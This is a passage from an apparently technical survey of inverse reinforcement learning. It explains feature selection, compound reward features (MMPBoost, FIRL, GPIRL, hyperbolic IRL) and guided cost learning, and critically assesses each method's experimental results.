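Three hypothetical drivers have the same average speed of 50. The first always drives at 50, the second spends half the time at 30 and half at 70, and the third spends four fifths of the time at 40 and one fifth at 90. Average speed does not distinguish them. Average squared speed distinguishes the first driver, at 2,500, from the other two, who are both at 2,900. No reward that is quadratic in speed can distinguish the second driver from the third, even if the demonstrator's main concern is never to exceed 80.

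The guarantee also applies only to the full list of candidate features. If selection drops the squared speed, for example, the learner no longer has to match the spread of the demonstrator's speeds.

### Ranking candidates by F-statistic

To score the candidates, Baimukashev and colleagues start from the maximum-entropy model, in which a trajectory's log-probability equals its return minus log Z. If Z is the same for all trajectories, differences in log-probability come entirely from the features in the reward. Features that predict a trajectory's probability are therefore good candidates for the reward.

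The method estimates the unknown probabilities from the demonstrations. It places a small Gaussian bump on every recorded state and averages the bumps, so the density is high wherever the demonstrator spent a lot of time. Each trajectory's label is the logarithm of the product of its states' densities.

Next, the method compares each candidate's total along every trajectory with the labels, one candidate at a time, and computes an F-statistic:

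F = r²(n − 2) / (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the feature and the labels, and n is the number of trajectories. With 200 trajectories, a correlation of 0.1 gives an F of 2, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 66. The method keeps the candidates with the highest F values and fits their weights by maximum-entropy IRL, using reinforcement learning to train a new policy after each update. Scoring takes little compute because the work grows only in proportion to the number of candidates.

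### Results on three control tasks

The demonstrators were policies trained on each task's true reward. The task in Pendulum is to swing a pendulum up and hold it there, in CartPole to balance a pole on a moving cart, and in Acrobot to swing a two-link arm above a certain height. The table gives the average true return over ten test runs, where higher is better. The benchmark is a policy trained directly on the true reward.

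| Features | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −467.78 | 8.4 | −500 |
| Random selection | −846.87 | 8.41 | −499.83 |
| Hand-picked | −214.13 | 92.86 | −500 |
| All candidates | −220.81 | 114.71 | −132.32 |
| Selected by F-statistic | −216.84 | 454.9 | −134.64 |
| Benchmark | −156.99 | 500 | −73.50 |

Selection clearly raised the return only on CartPole, where the policy trained with the selected features kept the pole up about four times as long as the one trained with the full list. On Pendulum and Acrobot, the two returns differed by 4 points or less, while the benchmark's own scores have standard deviations of 89 and 18, so selection gave a reward with fewer features that worked about as well. Policies trained on either reward scored below the benchmark's average, and on Acrobot, where each step gives a reward of −1, they took nearly twice as many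 steps as the benchmark policy.

The full list contains every selected feature, so it could have expressed the same CartPole reward by setting the other weights to zero. It must therefore have failed because training did not find suitable weights. Baimukashev and colleagues suspect noise or accidental correlations, which a shorter list reduces, but they did not test this. On Pendulum and Acrobot, they found that the selected features led to states much closer to the demonstrator's, as measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of states would have to move to match the other.

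These results concern imitation. The true reward on CartPole is +1 for every step until the pole falls, and on Acrobot it is −1 for every step until the arm is high enough. Neither is a polynomial in the state variables, so the learned rewards are substitutes that produce similar behaviour. They were not tested in a changed environment, where they might not do so.

### Scoring features without alternatives

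The probability estimate treats the states in a trajectory as independent, although each state largely determines the next, so reordering the states would not change the label. Trajectory length can also distort the scores, because the label and the feature totals are both sums over the steps. On a task such as Acrobot, where attempts vary in length, a feature may correlate with the labels only because both depend on length.

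Treating Z as a constant causes another difficulty. Z sums over the trajectories available from a given starting state, so it is the same for two demonstrations only if they start in the same state. The starting states in these experiments were random, so some of the variation in the labels reflects where the demonstrator started, not what it chose to do.

The more basic problem is that the scores come only from variation within the demonstrations, so they don't measure whether a feature separates the demonstrator from the alternatives. If the courier always takes route A, every feature has the same total on every trip and no correlation exists. The lawn count is always zero because the courier avoids lawns, so it gets no score even though it helps explain the choice of A. Now suppose sunshine is also a candidate feature and four days in five are sunny. Sunny trips are then more common than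 cloudy ones, so sunshine predicts a trip's probability perfectly and gets the highest possible score, although it doesn't help explain the choice of A.

A courier who makes mistakes provides some variation, but scoring one feature at a time can still go wrong, even if the learner knows the courier's choice probabilities exactly. Suppose the courier follows the maximum-entropy model and takes A, B and C with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Then 200 trips in these proportions give the following scores.

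| Feature | Correlation with log-probability | F-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Lawn cells | −0.50 | 67 |
| Shaded cells | +0.50 | 67 |
| Steps | −0.003 | 0.002 |
| Parcels | undefined | undefined |

A learner that keeps two features will keep lawn and shade, under which A and C always tie. It will drop steps because the shortcut and the long way are both unlikely, so their opposite effects cancel out. Fitting the weights afterwards compares the demonstrations with other behaviour, but it can't restore a feature that selection has removed.

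Greedy selection avoids this mistake. *Greedy Algorithms for Sparse Reinforcement Learning* explains that a greedy method adds the feature that correlates most strongly with the error left after fitting the features already chosen. Once the method has chosen lawn, the correlation with the remaining error is zero for shade and −0.51 for steps. The greedy learner therefore picks lawn and steps, although it could equally have started with shade, which has the same score as lawn.

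The F-statistic probably works as well as it does on Pendulum and CartPole because a good policy spends most of its time near the goal. The density of the demonstrator's states is therefore highest there, and features that measure distance from the goal predict that density. Density would be a much poorer guide to a courier's goal, because delivering a parcel takes only a moment of a long trip.

### The follow-up on simulated robots

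Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues addressed some of these weaknesses in their next paper, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024). They estimate the probability of each state given the one before it, so the order of the states now matters. They also add products of three state variables to the candidates. With 17 variables, there are 1,139 possible products of up to three, far more than the 150 demonstrations. An ordinary regression on all these products would overfit, so they still score each feature separately.

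They also add clumsy trajectories from a policy trained for only 40,000 steps, and give each one a random label from the range of the lowest tenth of the demonstrators' labels. A feature that differs between skilled and clumsy behaviour can now score well even if it hardly varies among the demonstrations. The contrast is crude because the labels are assigned rather than estimated. Adding these trajectories also doesn't fix the problem with the courier's steps. If trips along A have a high label and equal numbers of trips along B and C have a low one, the average number of steps is 6 in both groups, so the number of steps still has no correlation with the labels.

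The tests used four simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward and lose some for using high torque. The state includes neither the distance travelled nor the torque, so the learner has to find substitutes, such as velocity. The table gives average true returns.

| Robot | Features kept | State variables only | Hand-picked | Selected | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 10 | 1,222 | 975 | 2,110 | 2,901 |
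| Walker2d | 16 | 1,157 | 1,233 | 3,108 | 4,242 |
| HalfCheetah | 12 | 4,923 | 4,991 | 5,514 | 6,806 |
| Ant | 20 | 1,681 | 1,095 | 2,236 | 1,970 |

The selected features gave the highest return of any feature set on all four robots, and on the first three they reached between 73% and 81% of the demonstrator's return. On Ant they exceeded it, but returns there varied by about 1,000 between runs, so both that result and the lead over plain state variables are uncertain. Random selections scored between −777 and 471. The selected features also did better than two adversarial methods, which learn the reward in a neural network, though one of these came close on HalfCheetah with 5,264. Baimukashev and colleagues did not test the full list of candidates, so we can't tell from this experiment whether selection improved on using all of them, as it had on CartPole.

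The finished reward is short enough to read. For HalfCheetah it has twelve terms, six of which include forward velocity. When the researchers doubled the weight on velocity alone, the average speed rose from 0.12 to 0.17, and when they halved it, the speed fell to 0.09, but these differences are smaller than the variation within each setting. A policy also learned to run from scratch using only this reward, a retraining test that some learned rewards fail. The correlation between the learned and true returns was 0.78, but the researchers measured it on trajectories from the demonstrator, so it is weak evidence of how the reward ranks worse behaviour. They acknowledge the lack of real robots and human demonstrators as a limitation.

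### Choosing how many features to keep

Ranking orders the candidates but doesn't determine how many to keep. Qu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, treat this choice as a trade-off between fit and complexity. In a revised version, they criticise the first F-statistic method for ignoring complexity and for using only states, not actions.

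Their method compares classes of features, each containing the one before. For each class, it finds the weights under which small changes to the demonstrator's policy change its value least, since an optimal policy cannot be improved. It then adds a complexity penalty that grows with the number and size of the features and shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations. The method therefore favors a simple class when there are few demonstrations and can select a richer one as the number grows.

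Qu and colleagues tested this on a simulated linear system with a reward that was quadratic in both states and actions. They gave the method five candidate classes, from linear to cubic, and 1,000 demonstrations. The method chose the correct class in most of 50 trials and occasionally chose a simpler one.

The method's measure of fit compares the demonstrator's policy only with slightly different policies. It also fails to exclude constant features, since a reward based only on a constant feature fits any policy perfectly. The method requires the weights to add up to 1, which rules out the zero reward but not a constant one. Somebody would have to remove constant features from the candidates first.

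*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the smallest number of features without a fixed list of candidates. Suppose a reward changes over time but is always a weighted sum of the same two features. A matrix with one row for the reward at each moment then has rank at most 2, however many moments there are. The method searches for a low-rank matrix that explains the behaviour, and finds the features and weights together. In a simulation with one feature for a home and another for water, it recovered both more cleanly than an earlier method. However, the researchers first had to align the result with the true features, because two different mixtures of the home and water features can express the same rewards.

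When the data don't distinguish between candidates, the learner can also ask a person. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses statistical patterns to find the features that the teaching data leave underspecified, and directs the person's attention to those features when asking which of several behaviours they prefer. For the courier, a useful question would be whether to take route D or route E in the second yard, where lawn and shade increase together. But the method needs an existing list of candidates, so it can ask about shade only if shade is on the list.

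## Building compound features from simple ones

A list of candidate features can include everything the demonstrator cares about, yet no weighted sum of those features may describe the demonstrator's preferences. For example, a driver might go fast on an open road but slow down near police cars. No weighted sum of speed and proximity to police cars describes this driver's preferences, because the value of going fast depends on whether a police car is near. The reward needs a compound feature built from these simpler component features.

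### Why a weighted sum is not enough

Let F be 1 when the driver is going fast and 0 otherwise, and let P be 1 when a police car is near and 0 otherwise. The table compares a linear reward on F and P with the reward this driver might have.

| Situation | Linear reward | Driver's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, no police car near | 0 | 0 |
| Fast, no police car near | w_F | 1 |
| Slow, police car near | w_P | 0 |
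| Fast, police car near | w_F + w_P | −2 |

Under the linear reward, going fast adds w_F whether or not a police car is near. For this driver it should add 1 on an open road and subtract 2 near the police. Adding a third feature, the conjunction F ∧ P ("F and P"), which is 1 only when both F and P are 1, solves the problem. With weights of 1 on F, 0 on P and −3 on F ∧ P, the reward matches the driver's exactly. It is still linear in the features, so every method for learning linear rewards still works.

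The conjunction F ∧ P also separates behaviours that its components can't. Suppose two drivers each spend half their time going fast (F) and a quarter of it near police cars (P). One is never fast near the police, and the other always is. Their averages for F and P are the same, so every linear reward on F and P gives them the same value, but their averages for F ∧ P are 0 and 0.25.

We can check whether a reward combines two features by computing the mixed second difference, R(1,1) − R(1,0) − R(0,1) + R(0,0). It is zero if each feature contributes separately. For the driver's reward it is −2 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −3, which is the weight on the conjunction.

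Baimukashev and colleagues also used compounds as candidates, but limited them to products of at most three state variables. Listing every conjunction is rarely possible. Each component can appear in a conjunction, appear negated or be absent, so M components allow up to 3^M conjunctions, or about 600 trillion for the 31 components in one of the driving tests below. The methods in this section therefore build compounds as the demonstrations require them, or learn a reward that combines features without listing compounds.

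### MMPBoost: new features from a classifier

*Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, 2007) extends maximum margin planning (MMP), which learns costs, the negative of rewards, as a weighted sum of given features. MMP searches for weights that give the demonstrated path a lower cost than every other path by a margin, which is larger for paths that differ more from the demonstration. The extension, MMPBoost, adds new features when the given ones can't achieve this.

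Its inputs are maps with feature values for every cell, a demonstrated path across each map, and a planner that finds the cheapest path. Each round has five steps:

1. Fit weights to the current features and compute the cost of every cell. Then lower the cost of all cells off the demonstrated path, so that the demonstration has to win by a margin.
2. Use the planner to find the cheapest path on this altered map.
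3. Label the cells on the planned path +1 and the cells on the demonstrated path −1.
4. Train a classifier, usually a small decision tree, to predict these labels from the original features.
5. Apply the classifier to every cell of every map, and add its output to the list of features.

Suppose the current costs favour going fast everywhere. The planned drive and the demonstration then match on the open road, where the same states get both labels, which cancel out. Near a police car, the planned drive is fast and the demonstration is slow. A decision tree that splits on speed and then on whether a police car is near isolates the states that are fast and near the police, all of which have the label +1. The tree's output is a new feature, and a positive cost on it discourages speeding near the police.

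Ratliff and colleagues tested this on routes that people had drawn on overhead images. The only features were the greyscale image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. Linear MMP, which could only add up versions of the same picture, gave nearly the whole map the same high cost and planned almost straight routes. The first feature MMPBoost added was largely a road detector, and its routes on a new area matched the human ones well. MMPBoost even did better than linear MMP with extra features that people had designed for these images.

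Ratliff and colleagues also used 301 short stretches of an operator driving a large off-road robot by remote control. After a few rounds, MMPBoost's paths were closer to the operator's than those of a cost system that engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests. In one case, the engineered system cut through dense woods, while the operator and MMPBoost stayed on a narrow track. However, MMPBoost started with the engineers' own feature maps. Ratliff and colleagues mention no held-out examples for this test, so some of the improvement could be overfitting.

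MMPBoost never discards a feature, which is its main weakness. Accidental differences between the planned and demonstrated paths can also easily distort its new features, because the classifier learns only from cells on those paths. If the planned drive passed the police car in the left lane and the demonstration passed it in the middle lane, lane would predict the labels as well as speed does. The new feature might then penalise the left lane everywhere.

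### FIRL: conjunctions from a regression tree

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) introduces FIRL, an algorithm designed to start from a large collection of components, most of them irrelevant. FIRL takes as input the demonstrations, the components and the decision process without its reward. It then alternates between an optimisation step and a fitting step.

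The optimisation step looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's actions are optimal. Many rewards meet this condition, so FIRL picks one as close as possible to what the current features can express. This is a quadratic program because it minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. The reward can still differ from what the current features can express where the demonstrations require it, and these differences show where a compound feature is missing.

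The fitting step grows a regression tree that predicts the new reward from the components. Each branch divides the states by whether one component is true of them. Suppose the optimisation step gives a reward of 1 to going fast with no police car near, −2 to going fast near a police car and 0 to going slowly. The tree first splits on speed and then, for fast states only, on police cars. This produces three leaves: slow, fast with no police car near, and fast with a police car near. The last two are conjunctions of components. Splitting on the colour of other cars wouldn't improve the prediction, so the tree doesn't use colour. The leaves become the features for the next optimisation step.

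FIRL returns the reward and the constructed features, so a user can apply the reward in any new environment where the components are defined.

A tree places each state in exactly one leaf, so some simple rewards need many leaves. Suppose a driver has independent preferences among four speeds and three lanes. A weighted sum needs only seven features, but a tree may need twelve leaves, one for every pair of speed and lane. FIRL also assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, so if the demonstrator makes a mistake, FIRL has to find a reward that makes the mistake optimal.

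### The highway experiment

In a supplement to the paper, Levine and colleagues compared FIRL with MMPBoost and older methods, using demonstrations from two drivers on a simulated highway. The lawful driver goes fast but doesn't speed in the right lane, and the outlaw goes fast but doesn't speed near police cars. Both rules combine speed with another feature.

MMPBoost can't discard irrelevant features, so Levine and colleagues built two variants that start with a single feature and bring in others only through the classifiers. Variant S starts with a feature that marks the lowest speed, 1. The researchers expected it to do best because the other methods kept wrongly slowing to that speed. Variant L starts with a feature that marks the middle lane. All versions used decision trees of depth 5, with 8 rounds for standard MMPBoost and 16 for the variants.

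In the table, misprediction is how often the learned policy's action differs from the demonstrator's, and distance is the gap between their feature expectations.

| Method | Lawful: misprediction | Lawful: distance | Lawful: average speed | Outlaw: misprediction | Outlaw: distance | Outlaw: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.375 |
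| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
| MMPBoost, variant S | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| MMPBoost, variant L | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 | 25.6% | 0.067 | 1.795 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| Linear MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

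FIRL came closest to both drivers. For the lawful driver, its distance was 0.025, compared with 0.088 for variant S and 0.113 for MMPBoost. The misprediction rates were much closer together, at 22.9%, 24.1% and 27.2%. This fits Arora and Doshi's warning about counting disagreements.

Average speed is no better a guide. Variant S exactly matches the lawful driver's average of 2.410, but in videos on a new stretch of road, its policy sometimes speeds in the right lane. When trained on the outlaw, it often speeds near police cars. Standard MMPBoost got almost no benefit from the extra compounds. It did about as well as linear MMP, and its policy drives a short distance and then slows to a speed of 1.

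Levine and colleagues think the difference comes from how much of the environment each method covers. MMPBoost's classifiers compare only two paths, so a new feature can have unwanted effects elsewhere. FIRL's optimisation step covers the whole state space, including states that neither path visits. Levine and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition and leave a theoretical comparison to future work.

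The paper that introduced FIRL also ran this comparison, designed the two MMPBoost variants and chose their settings. It tried a range of settings and gave variant S a starting feature known to be relevant. But it reports no margins of error, so small differences, such as 24.2% against 24.8% misprediction for the outlaw, may mean little. The gap in feature expectations is larger and appears for both drivers. This is good evidence that FIRL handles irrelevant components better than MMPBoost on this task, where the demonstrators are optimal and their rules are short conjunctions.

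### A prior over conjunctions

Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed two of FIRL's restrictions. Their method lets a state belong to several compounds at once and allows for mistakes by the demonstrator. It takes the same inputs as FIRL, with components that are either true or false of each state.

The method treats the compounds as unknowns and gives them a prior, which is a probability assigned before seeing any data. The prior covers which components to use, which compounds each one belongs to, and whether it is negated in each. It favours using few components and makes each one equally likely to be negated or not.

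Choi and Kim assign components to compounds using the Indian buffet process, which doesn't require fixing the number of compounds in advance. The name comes from an analogy with customers choosing dishes, and here the components are the customers and the compounds are the dishes. The first component joins a random number of compounds, with an average of α. The i-th component joins each existing compound with probability ζ/i, where ζ is the number of components already in it, and starts α/i new ones on average. With α = 1 and 31 components, the prior produces about four compounds on average. Data can justify more, but each extra compound has to explain enough of the behaviour to outweigh the prior.

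The model of the demonstrator is

P(a|s) ∝ exp(η Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and η sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. The algorithm starts with some set of compounds and weights and changes one part at a time, for example by adding a component to a compound, negating it or proposing a new compound. It accepts or rejects each change at random, with odds that favour compounds and weights that explain the demonstrations well and are probable under the prior. The output is the average reward over many such rounds, together with the most probable list of compounds. The method can be slow in large environments, because Q has to be recomputed whenever a proposed change alters the reward.

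Choi and Kim tested their method on objectworld, a grid with coloured objects scattered at random. Each component records whether the nearest object of a given colour is within a given distance. In their version, a cell is near colour 1 if an object of that colour is less than 3 cells away, and near colour 2 if an object of colour 2 is less than 2 cells away. The true reward is 1 in cells near both colours, −2 in cells near colour 1 only, and 0 elsewhere. FIRL used 21 features to describe this reward, while Choi and Kim's method needed four.

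| Weight | Learned feature |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | near colour 1 and near colour 2 |
| −11.53 | near colour 1 and not near colour 2 |
| −7.29 | near colour 1, not near colour 2, and less than 9 cells from colour 3 |
| 0.51 | not less than 9 cells from colour 3 |

The list contains both true compounds, but it also includes colour 3, which has no effect on the true reward. The learned reward for a cell near only colour 1 is −18.82 if colour 3 is less than 9 cells away and −11.02 if it isn't. Compounds give spurious features like colour 3 more ways to enter the learned reward. The readable output makes this one easy to find, at least for someone who knows that colour 3 shouldn't matter.

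On objectworld, the policies from this method lost less true reward than FIRL's, in both the original grids and new ones. When the demonstrator's policy included random moves, the method also did better than the Gaussian-process method described below. Choi and Kim then ran a highway test with 31 components and a driver who, much like the outlaw, avoids speeds of 3 or 4 within a distance of 2 from a police vehicle. From 200 steps of optimal driving, FIRL learned a reward that looked very different from the true one, although it had succeeded on a similar task in its original experiment.

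Choi and Kim also used GPS records of 500 trips by ten taxis in San Francisco, on a network of 20,531 road segments. Their method predicted 86.3% of turns and 48.7% of the route by distance. A Bayesian method that used the same components without compounds reached 85.0% and 46.9%, so compounds seem to add less than two percentage points on either measure. The maximum-entropy model reached 80.3% and 42.8%, and the shortest path 77.1% and 32.9%. Six of the nine learned features were single components, such as hard left turns. The compound with the largest weight penalised turns on a highway other than the soft right turn onto an exit ramp. These drivers' preferences seem to have been close to a weighted sum of single components, unlike those in the simulated tasks, where researchers chose a reward that required compounds.

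### Relevance scales in a Gaussian process

A year after FIRL, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, proposed a method that doesn't build explicit compounds. Their algorithm, GPIRL, assumes that similar states have similar rewards, and it learns which features count towards similarity. It uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, with a kernel that says how closely the rewards of two states should agree:

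k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σ λ_j (x_j − x′_j)²)

Here x and x′ are the feature values of the two states, β sets the overall size of the variation in reward, and λ_j is the relevance scale of feature j. Suppose β is 1, and the relevance scale is 1 for distance to the police and 0.01 for lane number. If two states differ only by 3 car lengths in distance, the kernel falls from 1 to about 0.01, but if they differ only by one lane, it falls to 0.995. The rewards can then vary with distance from the police but hardly at all with lane. If speed also has a high scale, "fast near the police" and "fast on the open road" can have unrelated rewards, so GPIRL can learn the driver's rule without a separate feature for it.

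GPIRL takes demonstrations, the decision process without its reward, and features that can be continuous. It first chooses a set of states, called inducing points, whose rewards it will learn directly. Levine and colleagues used every state that the demonstrator visited, plus some random ones. The algorithm then searches for the rewards at these points and the relevance scales that together maximise

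log P(demonstrations | reward) + log P(rewards at the inducing points, scales)

The first term measures how well the reward explains the demonstrations under the maximum-entropy model. The second favours smooth rewards and, through a sparsity penalty, small relevance scales. The Gaussian process predicts the rewards of all other states and can do the same in new environments. The output is a reward function with one relevance scale per feature, and these scales show which features matter but not how they combine.

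The search can stop at a solution that is only locally best, so Levine and colleagues restarted it several times from random points. Each step also inverts a matrix, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inducing points. The basic kernel assumes that the reward is about equally smooth everywhere, which is a poor fit for a rule that changes abruptly two car lengths from a police car. For continuous features, Levine and colleagues used a modified kernel that gives more detail around a learned threshold, but it made bad local solutions more of a problem.

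On objectworld, given 16 or more demonstrations that included mistakes, GPIRL consistently learned rewards whose policies performed as well as the true reward's. Adding irrelevant colours did little harm. FIRL did worse, probably because it built an overly complex reward under which even the demonstrator's errors were optimal.

In a highway task where the driver avoids speeding near police, GPIRL did modestly better than FIRL and the linear maximum-entropy method on the training roads and much better on new ones. The other methods had found rewards that worked on the training roads but used the wrong features. Human demonstrations gave similar results to simulated ones, which could have favored GPIRL because their mistakes came from the same maximum-entropy model it assumes. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks that are hard for linear rewards. They expect the older methods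 to do about as well when good features for a linear reward are already available.

### Combined effects in museum visits

In *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) combine features by measuring distance. Their model learns a single vector θ with one entry per feature. The reward of a state is −½d², where d is the distance between θ and the state's feature vector φ. θ is therefore a kind of ideal point, and a state's reward falls as φ gets further from it.

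With ordinary Euclidean distance, each feature makes its own separate contribution to d², so the model can't express combined effects. Hyperbolic space is curved, and distances in it don't split up in this way. For a curvature of −1, Rusu and colleagues add one coordinate to each vector, φ₀ = √(1 + ‖φ‖²) and θ₀ = √(1 + ‖θ‖²), and compute

d = arcosh(θ₀φ₀ − θ · φ)

The extra coordinate φ₀ depends on all the features at once. With two features and θ = (0, 0), raising one feature from 0 to 1 lowers the reward by 0.39 if the other is 0, but by only 0.27 if the other is 1. The mixed second difference is 0.12. In Euclidean space, each change would lower the reward by 0.5, and the mixed second difference would be zero.

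The formula restricts which combinations the model can learn. Going fast raises φ₀ from 1 to 1.41 if the other feature is 0, but only from 1.41 to 1.73 if it is 1, so going fast is relatively more attractive when the other feature is present. If that feature marks being near the police, no choice of θ makes the driver speed up on the open road and slow down near police cars. Some choices of θ do produce this behavior if the feature instead marks being clear of the police. A conjunction in FIRL can be negated, so it doesn't have this limitation.

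Rusu and colleagues first tested the model on a 32-by-32 objectworld grid with 50 objects. They compared it with a linear reward, a Euclidean version and DeepIRL, which computes the reward with a neural network. The hyperbolic models outperformed the others, and the one with a curvature of −4 did best as the number of demonstrations grew, including in new grids. They did not test FIRL, Choi and Kim's method or GPIRL, so the experiment doesn't show whether hyperbolic distance improves on methods that already handle compound features.

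Their main data come from people walking through a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art, recorded by overhead cameras. They divided the floor into a grid of 30-centimetre cells and used 15 features: the distance to each of 13 exhibits and the visitor's two coordinates. Of the 26 recorded visits, 18 were used for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing. The hyperbolic model with a curvature of −4 produced the paths that were closest to the real ones on average and that ended closest to the right place. It has 15 parameters, compared with 1,601 for DeepIRL. The ranking of the models is uncertain because there were only four test visits.

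Rusu and colleagues computed the mixed second difference of the learned reward for all 78 pairs of exhibits to see which pairs had combined effects. The eight strongest effects all involved exhibit 3 or 12. The researchers then compared these effects with co-attendance, which measures whether visitors who came close to one exhibit also tended to come close to the other. The last column controls for the physical distance between exhibits. The p-values account for the 78 pairs coming from only 13 exhibits.

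| Reward model | Correlation with co-attendance | p-value | Correlation after removing distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.07 | 0.48 | −0.05 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| DeepIRL | 0.21 | 0.084 | 0.23 |
| Hyperbolic, curvature −25 | 0.48 | 0.0021 | 0.51 |
| Hyperbolic, curvature −4 | 0.52 | 0.0026 | 0.54 |
| Hyperbolic, curvature −1 | 0.42 | 0.0034 | 0.42 |

The comparison with the linear and Euclidean rewards is uninformative because their mixed second differences are zero by construction, so the small correlations in the table can only come from rounding errors. DeepIRL is a fairer comparison because a neural network can represent combined effects, and its correlation was weaker and not significant.

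The hyperbolic correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't show that visitors value particular combinations of exhibits. The model's 15 parameters determine both the separate effect of each exhibit and all 78 combined effects, so it can't adjust the effect for one pair without changing others. Co-attendance also has explanations other than preference. Two exhibits on the usual route to the exit would often be visited together even if visitors valued each one separately, and controlling for the distance between them doesn't remove the influence of the route.

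## Guided cost learning

Compound features are built from components that someone must define before learning starts. For a robot arm, this is often the hardest part. The arm's raw state is a list of joint angles, positions and velocities, and it is rarely obvious which combinations make one way of pouring better than another. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) trained a neural network to compute features from the raw state, and trained a policy for the task alongside it. Their work comes from control theory, so it uses costs instead of rewards.

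### Deep maximum-entropy IRL

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already put a neural network into the maximum-entropy model. Their method is DeepIRL, which Rusu and colleagues later used as a baseline in the museum. The network takes a state's features as input and gives the state's reward as output. By the chain rule, the gradient for the network's weights θ is a product of two factors, added up over all states:

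(μ_D − E[μ]) · ∂r/∂θ

The first factor is how often the demonstrator visits a state minus the frequency that the model predicts. The second is the effect of each weight on that state's reward, which backpropagation computes. Training therefore adjusts every layer of the network to raise the reward of states that the demonstrator visits more often than predicted.

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested this on a grid of red and blue cells. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells in a 3-by-3 neighbourhood are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. A single cell's colour is a weak predictor of the reward, and describing the reward with conjunctions requires covering 126 patterns with four blue cells and 126 with five. Choi and Kim's method did poorly. DeepIRL recovered the reward accurately. GPIRL needed many more demonstrations than DeepIRL because it assumes that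 similar states have similar rewards, and here changing one cell can switch the reward from positive to negative. On objectworld, which suits GPIRL better, DeepIRL needed more demonstrations to match GPIRL's performance.

In a further test, the network received only the raw map and used 3-by-3 filters to build its own spatial features. With enough demonstrations, it performed almost as well as it had with ready-made features. *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel* (2024) later applied the same framework to docking a boat, also using filters to extract the features.

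DeepIRL uses known transition probabilities to compute expected visits, working through every state. This is feasible on a grid with a thousand cells but not for a robot arm, because the arm's states are continuous and nobody can specify exactly how a plate will slide against a rack.

### The cost function

In guided cost learning, the cost of being in state x and applying motor torques u is

c(x, u) = ‖Ay + b‖² + w_u‖u‖², where y = f(x)

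Here f is the neural network and y is its list of learned features. Each row of A, with its entry in b, forms a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The cost adds the squares of these sums, so each row in effect penalises departures from a target. If one feature were the distance between a plate and its slot, a row with a weight of 1 and a constant of 0 would penalise the squared distance. The last term discourages violent movements. Finn and colleagues fixed its weight w_u in advance and learned A, b and the network's weights during training.

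The networks were small, and in simulation they had two hidden layers of 24 to 52 units, 20 or 100 output features, and 3,000 to 16,000 parameters. Finn and colleagues set the initial weights so that the features started as copies of the raw state, so the cost began as a simple quadratic function. They found that this initialisation made the learned cost generalise better.

### Estimating the partition function from samples

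The model of the demonstrator is the maximum-entropy one, with the cost c(τ) of a whole trajectory in place of negative return, so that p(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z. The loss is the average negative logarithm of this probability over N demonstrations:

L = (1/N) Σ c(τᵢ) + log Z

Z is now an integral of exp(−c(τ)) over all possible trajectories, which nobody can compute for a robot arm. But suppose the robot can produce trajectories from some known distribution q. Multiplying and dividing by q(τ) inside the integral gives

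Z = ∫ q(τ) · [exp(−c(τ)) / q(τ)] dτ

This is the average of the bracket over trajectories drawn from q. With M background samples, which are trajectories that don't come from the demonstrator, the estimate is

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ wⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(−c(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)

Dividing by q(τⱼ) applies an importance weight, which corrects for the sampler producing some trajectories more often than others. Suppose the courier's costs are currently 6, 7 and 8 for routes A, B and C, and a sampler takes the long way, C, on eight trips out of ten.

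| Route | Sampled trips | q | w for each trip | Share of total w | Share without dividing by q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0248 | 66.5% | 40.8% |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0091 | 24.5% | 15.0% |
| C | 8 | 0.8 | 0.0004 | 9.0% | 44.2% |

With the importance weights, the shares equal the model's probabilities for the three routes, and the average of w is 0.0037, the correct Z. Without them, the learner would treat C as the most likely route under its cost, only because the sampler takes it so often.

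To get the gradient, note that the derivative of wⱼ is −wⱼ times the derivative of the cost. The derivative of the logarithm then divides by the total, W = Σ wⱼ:

dL/dθ = (1/N) Σ dc(τᵢ)/dθ − Σ (wⱼ/W) dc(τⱼ)/dθ

Training moves against this gradient, so the first term lowers the cost of the demonstrations and the second raises the cost of the background samples, especially those with a large share of the weight. If the cost were linear in fixed features, the formula would reduce to the difference between demonstrated and expected features, with the expectation estimated from samples.

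### The two algorithms

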